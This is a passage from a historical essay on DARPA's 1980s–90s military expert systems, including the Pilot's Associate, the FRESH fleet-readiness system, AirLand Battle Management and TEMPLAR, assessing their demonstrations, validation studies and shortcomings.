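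The delay did not worry the sponsors. Much of the software was running on computers slower than the best available, and planners expected to move it to parallel machines around 1990. Lizza later called the demonstration "the pinnacle of the program". It was impressive, but because it was prepared, it gave little idea of how often the system would fail on cases its builders had not chosen.

Soon afterwards, the engineers lost much of their freedom to experiment. Roland and Shiman, drawing on a history by Lizza, report that DARPA ordered the Air Force to turn the project into a finished product for an existing aircraft, using computers already available. The Good Science Project attributes the change to the Air Force, which it says was extremely pleased with the demonstration. Lizza's version is more credible because he was there and the order shocked him.

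By the next demonstration, in November 1989, Lockheed had rewritten programs in faster languages and moved some of the expert systems to faster computers. To gain speed, the engineers had also replaced their loosely connected blackboard with a design in which the programs shared memory more directly. The system could now reason from less perfect sensor data, which mattered because radar reports in combat are often incomplete.

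Participants disagreed about the final demonstration, held in June 1992. Officially, it was an "unqualified success". David S. recalls that Air Force pilots praised it, and he writes that the team "changed the face of combat". Lizza thought the program had failed and wrote that the behavior of the cockpit displays was "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

Pilots may well have admired parts of the system even though Lizza disliked its displays. But David S. was recalling the highlight of his career two decades later, while Lizza was criticizing a program he had managed. The claim about combat is plainly too strong, since no Pilot's Associate had entered operational use by the end of the 1990s.

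### What was missing

Banks and Lizza had already explained part of the difficulty in 1991. They wrote that the design often needed "nonexistent technology" and that research had fallen short in reasoning under uncertainty, modeling pilots, development tools, and the verification and validation of knowledge-based systems. They also saw a benefit in finding these gaps, because DARPA had intended its applications to expose them.

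The landing gear shows why uncertainty matters. If a cockpit light indicates that a wheel has not locked, the fault may be in the wheel or in the light's circuit. Suppose a wheel fails to lock on 1 landing in 1,000, while the light gives a false warning on 2 in 1,000. Then only about one warning in three is real. Rouse and Hammer point out that a system that does not represent the light circuit will "confidently" conclude that the gear is not locked. A careful pilot would still treat the warning as real, but would want to know that the light might be wrong before deciding to abandon the aircraft or land it on its belly.

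MYCIN's certainty factors could represent uncertainty about a fixed set of facts, but a cockpit system has to revise its conclusions as events unfold. Researchers were beginning to work on this. *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems*, a 1988 technical memorandum for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a prototype that used the phase of flight, the pilot's activity and radar findings to estimate the likelihood of each of three competing pilot goals over the course of a flight. By then, Lockheed had been building its system for about two years.

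Air combat also required predictions about moving aircraft. According to the Good Science Project, the available technology could not recognize certain maneuvers or accurately predict the resulting positions. Without this ability, a tactics planner may recommend a response to the wrong maneuver.

Modeling the pilot was difficult partly because of how the engineers collected the pilots' knowledge. Rouse and Hammer report that pilots first recorded what they knew on paper forms, using a structure the engineers had already designed. The engineers then reworked the material considerably and rarely asked the pilots whether the changes were suitable.

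Pilots also tended to answer whatever question they were asked, even if it was the wrong one. An engineer might ask at what range the interface should report that one radar blip had become two. A pilot would probably give a distance, although the right answer depends on whether the pilot is attacking those aircraft or being attacked by them. Disagreements between pilots caused less trouble than the engineers had feared, because they were mostly about taste, such as how many symbols to show on a display.

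### Twenty-two problems in 37 minutes

In a study sponsored by NASA's Langley Research Center, Rouse and Hammer tried to supply a method of validation. They replayed a recorded mission in which four advanced fighters escorted eight F-15E fighter-bombers to an enemy airbase. They used a recording because a live run would still have been several times slower than real time. A retired Air Force pilot who had 5,000 flying hours and already knew the system well watched the displays and pointed out anything that looked wrong. He could not influence the flight.

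Each time the pilot objected, the researchers planned to trace the error back through the graph, from the display to the information requirement that had produced it, then to the plan behind that requirement and the goal behind the plan. They expected to find a faulty link along the way.

The researchers regarded the pilot's rejection of a display as strong evidence of a problem, but his acceptance as only weak evidence that the rules were right, because he might have accepted other displays too. To get equally strong evidence in the system's favor, they would have had to suggest displays that the rules excluded and see whether the pilot rejected them. They found such questions hard to invent while the mission was running.

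The session produced 22 problems in 37 minutes. Six of these repeat earlier ones, and another concerns a display that the researchers thought pilots would understand with experience. This leaves about fifteen separate faults, or roughly one every two and a half minutes.

Only one of the problems was a wrongly set number, although the knowledge base held more than 500 information requirements with five to ten settings each. Most of the others involved things the system could not represent, such as the pilot's need to see where certain friendly aircraft were or what lay on later parts of the route. Whenever the pilot had to evade a missile, the display switched to a side view, whether the missile had come from the ground or from high altitude.

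The tracing method was of little use because there was no faulty link to find. Rouse and Hammer concluded that the knowledge base worked correctly for the problems it was designed to represent. Like the frigate system's missing rule on drinking water, its faults were things the engineers had left out.

Engineers overlooked some decisions as the system grew. For example, they added a function that took over tasks from the pilot and announced each one. They had thought carefully about when it should take over a task, but had not separately considered when it should announce this. The pilot objected to being told about changes he could already see on his displays.

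Rouse and Hammer acknowledge that a study of one pilot and one mission cannot establish an error rate. The study also does not show how many of the faults would have led to a bad decision. But the researchers had little reason to exaggerate the faults, because their own company had helped to build the interface. A pilot less familiar with it might well have found more. The researchers doubted that flight tests alone would uncover this kind of problem, because people rarely plan tests for conditions they do not know about.

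### The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The Army adapted the idea for a future attack and scout helicopter. Its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was a five-year, $80 million program, more than three times the size of the two 1986 awards combined, without adjusting for inflation. The main account of its trials is *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (1999), by Christopher Miller of Honeywell and Matthew Hannen of Boeing. Both companies worked on the system.

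The basic design resembled Lockheed's. One program combined reports from different sensors, others assessed the battlefield and the helicopter's condition, and six planners dealt with routes, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance. An interface called the Cockpit Information Manager then arranged the displays for the two crew members.

Army helicopter missions suited this approach because crews train extensively in set procedures. Before takeoff, engineers could represent the mission as a network of expected tasks. In flight, the software compared events and the crew's actions with that network to estimate what the crew was doing. The interface also attempted less than DARPA had promised fighter pilots in 1983. It had to choose a useful map, which is easier than planning a dogfight.

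When an unexpected threat appeared, the interface removed navigation symbols from the map, zoomed in on the surrounding terrain, and showed the threat and the area within its reach. If the crew decided to attack, the interface could replace the copilot's flight display with a weapons display. Sensors might miss rifle fire from the ground, so the designers planned for the software to infer an attack from evasive maneuvers, weapon movements and radio calls.

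The Army's system also had four small buttons that displayed the software's inferences about the current mission phase, the most important task for each crew member and its own most important task. A pilot could press a button to correct a wrong inference. Earlier associates had offered no such direct way to inspect and change the inferred intent.

In February and March 1998, four crews of two pilots tested the system in Boeing's simulator. The pilots had averaged about 11 hours of simulator training and 14 hours of classroom training. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of an hour or more, half with the associate and half without. The helicopter had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment either way, so the testers could attribute any difference to the associate rather than to better hardware. Human players controlled friendly artillery, other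 helicopters and the command post, and crews chose their own tactics on the full missions.

The pilots rated the four display functions on a scale from 1 to 5, and three reached the passing score of 3.5 that the developers had set. On a standard workload questionnaire, the average score fell from 57 without the associate to 46 with it. The pilots felt less time pressure and thought they carried out their main tasks more effectively. They could switch off any of the display functions, but all eight pilots left every function on during the full missions.

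The crews were willing to tolerate the software's mistakes. It usually recognized when a crew was responding to a threat, but it sometimes inferred such a response when the crew meant to fly on. Miller suggests that the software's predictable behavior and the four buttons may have made these errors easier to accept.

These results are better evidence than a prepared demonstration, because several crews used the system in varied missions and compared it with a reasonable alternative, but they are still mostly opinions. Miller was still analyzing the measurements of the crews' performance, and pilots can like a system that leads them into error, particularly if automation bias keeps them from checking its advice enough. Time and money had also limited the trials. The software inferred the crew's intent for only one task, responding to contact with the enemy, and the developers left out the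 function that would have divided work between the crew and the computer.

### Which functions were shown

The table lists the main promised functions and the most demanding setting in which either program demonstrated each one. Speech is an exception because Texas Instruments developed the speech system separately under Strategic Computing.

| Promised function | Where it was shown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
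| Detect and handle malfunctions | Simulation | Stuck fuel valve, 1988 |
| Revise the mission plan | Simulation | New plan after the situation changed, 1988 |
| Recommend tactics | Simulation | Evasive action, 1988, though some maneuvers remained beyond the technology |
| Choose displays to suit the task | Simulation | Trials with eight helicopter pilots, 1998 |
| Infer the pilot's intent | Simulation | Fighter version for several plans, helicopter version for one task |
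| Take over routine tasks | Simulation | Fighter version only |
| Keep up with events | Simulation | Helicopter version, 1998 |
| Understand spoken commands | Flight | 200-word system installed in F-16s for testing by pilots, by 1987 |
| Learn from each pilot through training | Never, on the published evidence | Designers of the helicopter version entered pilots' preferences before the mission |

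The Army planned to begin flight demonstrations of its associate in July 1998, using a version that would position windows more predictably and make fewer false inferences during deliberate attacks. Miller's ratings all predate those flights, and the Army does not appear to have put the complete system into service. Honeywell looked for civilian uses. *Abnormal Situation Management* describes the company's plan to apply the technology in a $16.6 million program to help petrochemical plant operators deal with dangerous faults.

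Pilots and software did later share work in the air. In December 2020, an AI "co-pilot" and the human pilot of a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft shared use of the plane's radar, according to Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications*. In May 2024, an F-16 under AI control fought a mock dogfight with the Air Force Secretary aboard, according to the magazine *Flying*. He and the safety pilot did not touch the controls, so the flight tested how well software could fly and fight, not whether its advice would help a pilot do so.

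## Battle management for the Pacific Fleet

The Navy gave working officers Strategic Computing software two years before the Pilot's Associate flew its first simulated mission. DARPA's 1983 plan described a single battle management system, for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. By 1986 there were two naval programs, one at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and the other aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson*.

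The program ashore, called the Fleet Command Center Battle Management Program, planned five expert systems:

- FRESH, the Force Requirements Expert System, would monitor the readiness of the fleet's ships and help the staff assign them to tasks.
- CASES, the Capabilities Assessment Expert System, would compare the strength of American and hostile forces.
- CAMPSIM, the Campaign Simulation Expert System, would simulate the outcome of different courses of action.
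- OPGEN, the Operations Plan Generation Expert System, would draft plans to carry out a given strategy.
- STRATUS, the Strategy Generation and Evaluation Expert System, would help develop strategy for a whole theater of war.

The Navy, rather than DARPA, set the requirements for these systems. Developers began with FRESH, the system closest to ordinary staff work. An officer can check whether a ship's radar works, but cannot check in advance whether a prediction of a campaign's outcome is correct.

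### A test bed beside the headquarters

In 1985, the program's team installed computers in a room near the operational headquarters. This test bed was running by March 1986. It received the same data as the headquarters, but the team isolated it so that a mistake there could not affect ships at sea. Experienced officers and technicians tried the software under working conditions and told the developers what was wrong with it. The first FRESH prototype arrived in June, and by the end of August the team had demonstrated it to DARPA and the Navy. This version accepted questions in English, using a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, including ships' names and naval terms.

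Sherwood (1988), a naval supply officer who visited Pearl Harbor, described the system in detail in his master's thesis, *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)*. He reports that Texas Instruments and BTG built it. A knowledge engineer from Texas Instruments drew the rules from officers on the fleet staff. The developers wrote the software one small problem at a time, starting with questions such as whether one ship could replace another, and delivered a new version every 45 to 90 days. Lockheed's team, by contrast, went 20 months between its first two major demonstrations of the Pilot's Associate.

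This arrangement gave FRESH's developers much of what XCON's developers had at Digital Equipment Corporation. Ships reported problems every day, so the developers did not have to invent test cases, and the people who found errors would also use the corrected version. The Good Science Project adds that installing the system early removed a common obstacle to adoption. Customers often distrust laboratory results and dread installation, but FRESH was already installed and running on the fleet's own data.

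### What FRESH did when a radar failed

FRESH handled a problem with a ship in five steps:

1. The ship reports a failure or a change in its condition, with ratings for its overall readiness and for each kind of mission.
2. FRESH compares the ratings with thresholds that the staff has set, and issues an alert if one of them reaches its threshold.
3. If the ship can no longer do its task, FRESH looks for others that meet the threshold for that mission and ranks them by how well they could do it.
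4. On request, it explains the ranking and lists the work that a replacement would miss.
5. An officer decides which ship to send.

The thesis includes practice scenarios that Navy specialists in San Diego wrote for FRESH. In one, the cruiser *Worden* is due to leave Pearl Harbor in three days for a passage through the Sea of Japan. The mission requires a particular air-search radar, and the *Worden*'s breaks down. An officer could ask FRESH how long the repair should take and which other cruisers in Pearl Harbor carry the same radar. If the *Halsey* looked suitable, the officer would then ask about its schedule, the condition of its radar and its remaining fuel.

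The choice also had to follow Navy policy, which limited a ship to six months deployed, followed by twelve months operating from its home port. FRESH accounted for these limits when it selected replacements, and it could calculate the cost of the fuel each candidate would burn on the way. A planner working by hand would have had to collect the same facts from several reports.

According to Sherwood, FRESH worked best on hypothetical questions. An officer could ask what would happen if one ship replaced another, or if a cruiser left a carrier's escort, without altering the real data.

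The Atlantic Fleet still did this work by hand. Its staff had a database of ships' positions but not their equipment, so they relied on memory or looked up each ship. Finding a replacement for a disabled ship could take several people a full working day or longer. Hypothetical questions took so much labor that the staff rarely tried to answer them. If a minor fault looked likely to become a major one, they tended to wait until the ship was out of action before changing any schedules. FRESH let the Pacific staff do some planning that would not otherwise have happened, such as preparing a replacement in advance.

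Sherwood had no money to visit the Atlantic headquarters, so he learned about it by letter and telephone, largely from the submarine command. His estimates of the time the headquarters staff needed are therefore rough. But the Atlantic officers wanted FRESH, which is good evidence that they found the manual method burdensome.

### Fifteen hours to ninety minutes

The Good Science Project and earlier histories report that by 1987 FRESH could do in 90 minutes work that usually took the Pacific Fleet staff 15 hours. This tenfold gain is the most impressive number in the record of the program's applications, and it came from a system working on the fleet's own data, not from a prepared demonstration. Sherwood also watched the staff deal with equipment failures and saw work that had once taken several hours finished in minutes.

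If replacing the *Worden* took 15 hours, it would take up about a fifth of the three days before the mission. If it took 90 minutes, the staff could examine several alternatives in one morning and give the chosen crew more notice.

The figure measures only time, however, and the published accounts do not specify which tasks it covers or how often anyone timed them. A staff could reach a worse decision in 90 minutes than it used to reach in 15 hours. It might also spend some of the saved time checking the output. Supporters credited FRESH with more accurate decisions as well as faster ones. Sherwood, too, wrote that preliminary results showed it matching the staff in speed and quality, but he gave evidence only for speed. He said elsewhere in the thesis that he had not set out to prove the system's effectiveness.

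The test bed would have been a good place to find out whether FRESH improved staff decisions. Evaluators could have given the same equipment failures to two groups of officers, one with FRESH and one without, and asked senior commanders to judge the proposed replacements without knowing which group had chosen them. They could also have counted how often FRESH caught a staff error and how often it introduced one.

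### Errors in the data

FRESH's more ordinary problem was bad data, whereas the frigate readiness system described earlier failed because it lacked a rule about drinking water. FRESH's database contained duplicate entries, empty fields and incorrect data. The worst errors concerned each ship's equipment. The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, the Navy laboratory that supplied this information, had listed the first ship's equipment for every ship in its class. The office that kept the Navy's master equipment records estimated that, five years after construction of a class began, later ships shared at most half of the first ship's equipment.

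Such an error could easily affect a recommendation. FRESH might put a destroyer at the top of its list because the mission needed a certain radar, when only the first ship of that class had one. The explanation would not reveal the mistake, since it would cite the radar as a reason for the choice. Atlantic officers used slower methods, but an officer who looked up the individual ship was more likely to avoid this error.

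The data also varied in age, even though the test bed shared the headquarters' incoming reports. Positions of friendly and hostile ships arrived continuously. Readiness ratings came through a military computer network every six hours. That connection carried little else from the status report and nothing about the weapons aboard, so someone had to copy the weapons data by hand onto a tape that the staff loaded twice a week. People also typed in the reports of equipment failures, although the developers planned to automate this in the summer of 1988.

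Representatives of Texas Instruments and BTG told Sherwood that fully testing any part of FRESH was extremely difficult, if not impossible, because users could ask an almost unlimited number of questions. When an answer was wrong, the developers had trouble telling whether the fault was in the program or the database. This nearly doubled the time they needed to find a solution.

### How the staff used FRESH

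By 1987, the Navy was routinely using FRESH to monitor the readiness of its Pacific ships, but in March 1988 Sherwood called the real-time operational uses of the prototype "very limited". These descriptions can both be correct, because the staff regularly used FRESH mainly to produce a summary for their daily meeting, which listed ships that were only marginally ready for combat or not ready at all. Much of the rest of the system was still under development.

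The summary identified ships with poor ratings but omitted the reason, which was a serious gap because the cause could be anything from a major equipment failure to a lack of training in one area. Officers had to search FRESH for the cause, though the staff was working to add it to the summary. The Atlantic alternative was still worse in one respect, because officers there had to read every report in full and write their own summary, which took several hours a day.

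FRESH was much weaker at long-range scheduling. Its designers intended it to produce five-year schedules from which the staff would derive the quarterly ones. Instead, the staff spent weeks or months preparing the quarterly schedules by hand, and FRESH extended them. It also assumed that a carrier's escorts would always deploy with that carrier. Destroyers and carriers need maintenance at different times, so Sherwood thought the escorts' schedules deserved little trust beyond the first year.

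Despite these faults, he recommended that the Atlantic Fleet adopt FRESH. He compared the offer to giving a tractor to a farmer who had always plowed with a horse. He estimated that the changes the Atlantic staff wanted would take at least 27 person-months. FRESH had cost about $10 million to develop, less than DARPA awarded Lockheed for its version of the Pilot's Associate.

It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from AI. The Atlantic staff didn't even have a database of ships' equipment, so an ordinary one with a good search function would have saved them a lot of time. FRESH added rules for judging the seriousness of a failure and ranking replacements, and it let users ask questions in near-English. Comparing FRESH with a conventional database containing the same information would have shown what the rules contributed. This mattered little to the fleet staff, who just needed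 a useful tool, but it matters more in judging Strategic Computing, which had promised machine intelligence.

### CASES and the three systems after it

The developers began work on CASES in August 1987, nearly a year late, probably because of budget problems. CASES had a harder task than FRESH. A fleet staff can check an American ship's readiness by contacting the ship, but has to estimate a hostile ship's readiness from intelligence. To compare the two sides, the staff also has to judge how their ships, aircraft and submarines would perform against one another, with few peacetime results to check that judgment against.

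DARPA did not expect work on CAMPSIM, OPGEN and STRATUS to start until 1988. The naval programs had also counted on new parallel computers, but did not get some of them because of budget cuts. This was a particular problem for campaign simulation, since DARPA's 1983 plan had called for very fast simulations of each option.

The Good Science Project writes that some of the other expert systems were tested until they were ready for use, but it does not name them or report any results. The favorable verdict on the Pearl Harbor program therefore rests on FRESH, the only one of the five planned systems with a documented record of daily use in the 1980s. The functions closest to commanding a battle belonged to the other four.

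### The Combat Action Team at sea

The system aboard the *Carl Vinson* was called the Combat Action Team. It continued ZOG, a project begun in the 1970s by Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. ZOG was meant to help run the internal workings of an aircraft carrier. Newell later said, when asked, that it had contained no AI.

Carnegie Mellon planned a more ambitious new version that would assess threats to the carrier and its escorts and recommend responses. One component was an expert system that would recognize and announce potential threats, and another was an interactive map. A third would interview naval experts and turn their answers into rules, which might have reduced the labor of knowledge acquisition. It was supposed to get better at writing rules over time.

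The Navy installed the system for testing in early 1986. Fleet exercises in May convinced officers that it was useful, and in August they received an improved version before the carrier left for six months in the western Pacific. Their opinion carries some weight because they had tried the software in exercises. But the system could not run in real time, so it could help a staff prepare for the next day's operations or review the last exercise, but not yet provide the threat warnings and responses that Carnegie Mellon had planned.

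### Building a system that its developers could not see

Much of the knowledge in the Combat Action Team was secret, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers neither had security clearances nor wanted them. They had to guess what kind of information the system would need and build each version with invented data. Twice a year they sent the software to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, where cleared staff adjusted it and added the real knowledge. The center removed everything classified before returning it, so the researchers could not see what the Navy had added or how the system used it.

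This made validation especially difficult. The researchers could verify that the program handled their invented data correctly, but only the Navy could check whether it worked with the real data. Suppose someone entered the wrong range for an aircraft's missiles, so the system kept raising false alarms about that aircraft. The researchers might hear about the false alarms, but they could not see the entry that caused them and could search their own code for weeks without finding a fault.

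The process was also slow. With two exchanges a year, Carnegie Mellon had far fewer chances to correct mistakes than the developers of FRESH, who produced four to eight new versions a year. The Navy eased the problem by sending staff to Pittsburgh for long stays, who could explain what a carrier's officers needed even though they could not show the researchers the classified data.

The Good Science Project thinks the inconvenience was worth accepting to have some of the best people in the field, and that their work transferred to the ships well enough. The Navy's satisfaction after the May exercises supports this view. But those exercises could not show how much better the system would have been if its developers had seen its mistakes. Invented data also tends to match its inventors' expectations, while real reports contain the gaps and contradictions that cause a brittle program to fail.

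DARPA wanted officers at Pearl Harbor to be able to speak to FRESH, but its database was classified, so the Naval Ocean Systems Center designed a smaller, unclassified imitation for developing the speech software. One study for this project identified more than 600 words associated with command and control and the three sentence forms that participants used most. The imitation let researchers work on speech without clearances, but they would still have to adapt the results to the full system.

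### Compared with the 1983 description

The table compares the functions DARPA described in 1983 with what the two programs had produced by early 1988. DARPA wrote its description for a commander at sea, but FRESH served a headquarters ashore, so not every missing function is a fault in FRESH.

| Function described in 1983 | What the naval programs had by early 1988 |
|---|---|
| Warn of a developing problem | Daily readiness alerts at Pearl Harbor, without the cause |
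| Display the battle area | Maps of ships' positions and movements, but no full picture of a battle |
| Infer and rank the enemy's intentions | No demonstrated version |
| Propose courses of action | Ranked replacement ships at Pearl Harbor. Responses to threats were a goal of the *Carl Vinson* system |
| Simulate the outcome of each option | Fuel costs, travel times and missed tasks. Simulation of a campaign depended on CAMPSIM |
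| Explain why one option is better | Explanations of the ranking of replacement ships |
| Write and send the orders | No demonstrated version. FRESH could not automatically send a revised schedule to a ship |
| Compare events with the forecast | Updates on ships' positions and readiness, but no comparison with a predicted battle |
| Revise its own rules after each phase of an engagement | No demonstrated version. The developers revised FRESH themselves |
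| Understand natural language | Typed questions at Pearl Harbor, with speech still in development |

The Good Science Project concludes that the naval projects clearly met their short-term goals. That is fair if the goal was to help staffs plan faster. But DARPA described a more ambitious system, and most of its value to a commander in battle depended on judging what the enemy would do and how each response would turn out.

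FRESH proposed ships for tasks that someone had already decided were worth doing. It also received intelligence reports on the positions of Soviet, Chinese, North Korean and other forces, so an officer could see where a hostile ship was. Working out why it was there requires knowledge of its orders, its captain and the wider political situation, and an enemy may move ships to mislead. Corrections had made FRESH useful. When it had the wrong equipment listed for an American destroyer, somebody could check with the ship. A staff that misread a Soviet captain's intentions might never find out, so the developers of a system that judged intentions could lack the corrections they needed to improve it.

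## Expert systems for army plans, air missions and targets

While the Pacific Fleet's staff used FRESH to assign ships, DARPA was funding other systems that came closer to deciding what to attack. By 1987 it had added four applications to the three in its 1983 plan. One of them, AirLand Battle Management, was meant to help army staffs write battle plans and air staffs plan missions. Two others, ADRIES and SCORPIUS, were meant to find military objects in radar and satellite pictures. Roland and Shiman call the additions a mixed blessing because their designers had a better idea of what AI could deliver, but the new projects took money from the original ones.

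### A corps plan in two hours

AirLand Battle Management took its name from the army's doctrine for fighting in Europe. The staff of a corps, a formation of several divisions, took three days to prepare a battle plan. DARPA promised to cut this to two hours.

The planning software, FORCES, was to contain three expert systems. MOVES(C) would plan the movements of a corps, MOVES(D) those of a division, and FIRES(C) the corps' artillery support. A separate package, STARS, would give the army its own tool for building expert systems. Wedlake and Hirschberg (1991), in *AirLand Battle Management Program decision aids for battle management planning*, write that STARS would also let soldiers add new knowledge. DARPA had claimed this advantage for expert systems in its story of the radar that lost four aircraft.

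The army agreed in 1985 to share the cost. Teams at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas and Fort Sill in Oklahoma collected officers' expertise, and soldiers tried the prototypes as soon as they were ready. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, built a prototype called ANALYST for the 9th Infantry Division, which gave it enthusiastic reviews.

ANALYST used sensor reports to work out which enemy units were present. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* (1985), an air force planner said that preliminary work had identified units and their positions from as little as 20 percent of what there was to observe on the battlefield. That is impressive if the 20 percent is a fair sample, but an enemy can bias the sample by hiding some units and building dummies of others.

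DARPA expected to hand the program over to the army by 1990. In 1992 Lockheed was still developing it, and the army planned to install the finished version in its Maneuver Control System, the network that command posts used to share maps and orders.

### What the army's reviewers found

The Army Research Institute, which studies how soldiers work, reviewed version 1.2 of the software between August 1992 and March 1993. In 1994 it published the results in reports that share the title *Evaluation of the AirLand Battle Management Advanced Technology Demonstration Prototype Version 1.2*. They cover a program that drew routes for an advance (McKeown, 1994), a program that ranked those routes (Riedel, McKeown and colleagues, 1994), a program that forecast the condition of units (Flanagan, 1994), and the software's screens (Rappold and Flanagan, 1994).

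By then the software had two main parts. One analyzed the terrain and the strength of both sides. The other would develop courses of action, play them out and compare them. Only the first was ready for review, so seven years after the army joined the program, nobody could test the part of this version meant to produce a plan.

The route-drawing program worked in four steps:

1. It marked ground that vehicles could not cross, ignored small isolated patches, and added towns from a separate database.
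2. It drew the shortest line across each gap between neighboring blocked areas.
3. It rejected gaps that were too narrow for the unit. A brigade that needed 3 kilometers could not use a gap of 2.9, unless the user allowed it to squeeze by 100 meters.
4. It looked for the quickest route through the remaining gaps, using the speeds of mechanized forces moving by day with nobody opposing them.

If a brigade did not fit, the program could look for separate routes for its battalions and display their average as the brigade's route. This is risky because if one battalion passes north of a large forest and another south, the average may run through the forest.

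McKeown explained the method to six experts, one at a time, and collected their ratings and comments. They liked the idea of drawing routes automatically, but found the terrain data too sparse and thought quirks in the method made the routes worse than they should have been. The program also ignored unit boundaries and contaminated ground. McKeown concluded that it was "not adequate for use at this time". Even with improvements, the experts would have treated its routes as suggestions for drawing their own.

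The ranking program scored each route on measures such as forest cover and road access, multiplied each score by a weight the user chose, and added the results. On each measure the best route scored 1 and the worst scored 0, however close they were. If one of two routes was 41 percent forested and the other 43 percent, one would score 1 and the other 0, just as they would at 5 and 90 percent. The program estimated such figures from about 100 points on the map, and a random sample of that size would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Sampling error in a heavily weighted measure could therefore decide the ranking.

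Three officers reviewed this method, and they and the researchers found other faults. The program counted roads twice, which gave them more weight than the user intended. It measured room to maneuver by a route's total area, so a long, narrow route could score well. On each measure, it colored the best route green and the worst red, even if all the routes were good or all were bad.

The program's definition of "best" was more dangerous. When the army was defending, the program ranked the enemy's routes by how well they suited the defenders, so route 1 was the one the defenders would most like the enemy to take. Officers preparing a defense mostly want to know which route the enemy is likely to take. A tired officer who assumed route 1 was the most likely could have put the strongest defenses in the wrong place.

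The officers found it very useful to ask the computer about the terrain in a chosen area. One said he would probably use the rankings, and the other two were uncertain.

The forecasting program had too little knowledge to draw on. Its developer relied on an army manual with only one table of equipment losses, which covered only tanks in units that were defending or delaying against an enemy three or four times as strong. The developer also used the tank figures for howitzers, personnel carriers and helicopters, and the delaying-action figures for attacking units.

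The program also subtracted a number of vehicles each day instead of a percentage. If the number was four, a battalion with 50 tanks would lose 8 percent of them, while a unit with four vehicles of some vital type would lose them all. The program forecast the same fuel use for a battalion with a quarter of its equipment left as for a full one. It combined these forecasts into a single score for combat effectiveness, which officers could not correct, and passed it to another program that compared the strength of the two sides. Flanagan concluded that in its current form the tool "does not enhance the planning process".

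These reviews have limits. Version 1.2 was an interim prototype, and the institute was looking for faults while there was still time to fix them. Only one analyst examined the forecasting program, and the three officers who judged the ranking program saw slides, not the software. Other officers, who watched a demonstration, thought that forecasts of a unit's condition would be very useful. The reviewers were not trying to time a staff writing a plan, so the reviews neither confirm nor refute the promise of two hours. The findings do show that speed was not the main problem, because a staff using the program's forecasts could have finished a plan in two hours and still sent helicopters into battle on the assumption that they would survive like tanks.

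It is unclear how much of the AirLand Battle Management software survived. The Maneuver Control System later helped staffs analyze courses of action and send out orders, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says that modules the army added to it came from a project called PHOENIX. Separate evidence would be needed to show that the system also drew on AirLand Battle Management.

### TEMPLAR and the daily air plan

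An air force fights from an air tasking order, which sets out what each unit will attack or defend, when, and with which aircraft and weapons. In 1985 preparing one took 24 hours. Colonel Carl O'Berry, who commanded the air force's Rome Air Development Center in New York, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his staff thought they could "shrink that down to minutes". A computer would list possible targets, check which bombs and aircraft were available, and identify the need for refueling. O'Berry was referring only to the sifting of data that comes before "the real planning".

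The center had asked for bids on such a system, called TEMPLAR, that April. Roland and Shiman describe it as the part of AirLand Battle Management that would help NATO plan air missions in central Europe. But the expertise came from the Ninth Air Force in South Carolina. Its planners worked almost entirely by hand, with two spreadsheets and a database for entering orders. They had developed their methods over years and written down very little. They did much of the work in a standard way because they had no time to consider every combination of aircraft, weapons and targets.

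Siska, Press and Lipinski describe a mission plan as a set of forms in *Tactical Expert Mission Planner (TEMPLAR)*, the final report by the system's contractor, TRW. Either the planner or the program can fill in any blank, but the program may change only its own entries. This division of work between person and machine came from KNOBS, an earlier research system built at MITRE.

Suppose a planner enters a target and an attack time of 6 a.m., and the program picks a squadron, a bomb load and a refueling tanker. The planner knows that the squadron's crews are exhausted and enters a different squadron. When the program runs again, it can choose a new bomb load and tanker, but it has to keep the target, the time and the second squadron. The planner can thus act on a fact that the program has no rule for, such as the crews' exhaustion, and still have it do the arithmetic.

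This is better than having a program deliver a finished plan for approval, because the planner can correct a bad choice before later choices depend on it. It also means the program will build a plan around the planner's mistake unless one of its checks catches it.

TRW began work in September 1985 and installed the finished system at Rome in October 1988. With almost 350,000 lines of code, it was one of the largest AI programs the air force had received. Siska and colleagues judge the project a success because, they say, it showed that AI could handle the full-scale problem. This is the contractor's own verdict, and it does not cover whether TEMPLAR's plans were better than those of the Ninth Air Force's staff or produced faster. It is more persuasive that, after a year at the headquarters of Tactical Air Command, one copy moved to the Ninth Air Force, where working planners could use it.

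Those planners had little chance to correct the AI while TRW was building it. The contract required so many documents that the team spent most of the first year writing them. There was no ordinary planning system to start from, so TRW then had to build one without AI before it could settle what the AI should know. It delivered four prototypes along the way, but most of the AI appeared only in the final version. FRESH's developers, by contrast, could correct their rules every few months.

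Even the fuel calculations caused trouble. TRW hoped to reuse software from an earlier air force project, but found too many errors in it and could not obtain another version. It eventually copied the simplified formulas from the Ninth Air Force's spreadsheets, because they were at least consistent with the other things the planners had taught the company.

In March 1998, when the United States was considering air strikes on Iraq, its planners had a different tool, a newly completed network of workstations called the Contingency Theater Automated Planning System. Route Fifty's *DOD task order system is ready for Iraq air strikes* (1998) reports that the system combined databases of aircraft, weapons, terrain and targets. The software may have made orders faster to prepare, but staffs still issued one a day, each several hundred pages long.

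### BATTLE and the matching problem

The Naval Research Laboratory's BATTLE had the narrower task of ranking pairings of weapons and targets. DARPA also paid for a prototype expert system for tactical air targeting, which Callero, Waterman and Kipps developed at the RAND Corporation and describe in *TATR*.

Ranking the pairings is not enough to produce a good plan. In an invented example, a commander has one aircraft and one artillery battery, and wants to destroy a supply depot worth 10 points and a radar worth 8. Each score below is the target's value multiplied by the chance of destroying it.

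| | Depot (10 points) | Radar (8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 90 percent: 9.0 | 80 percent: 6.4 |
| Artillery | 70 percent: 7.0 | 10 percent: 0.8 |

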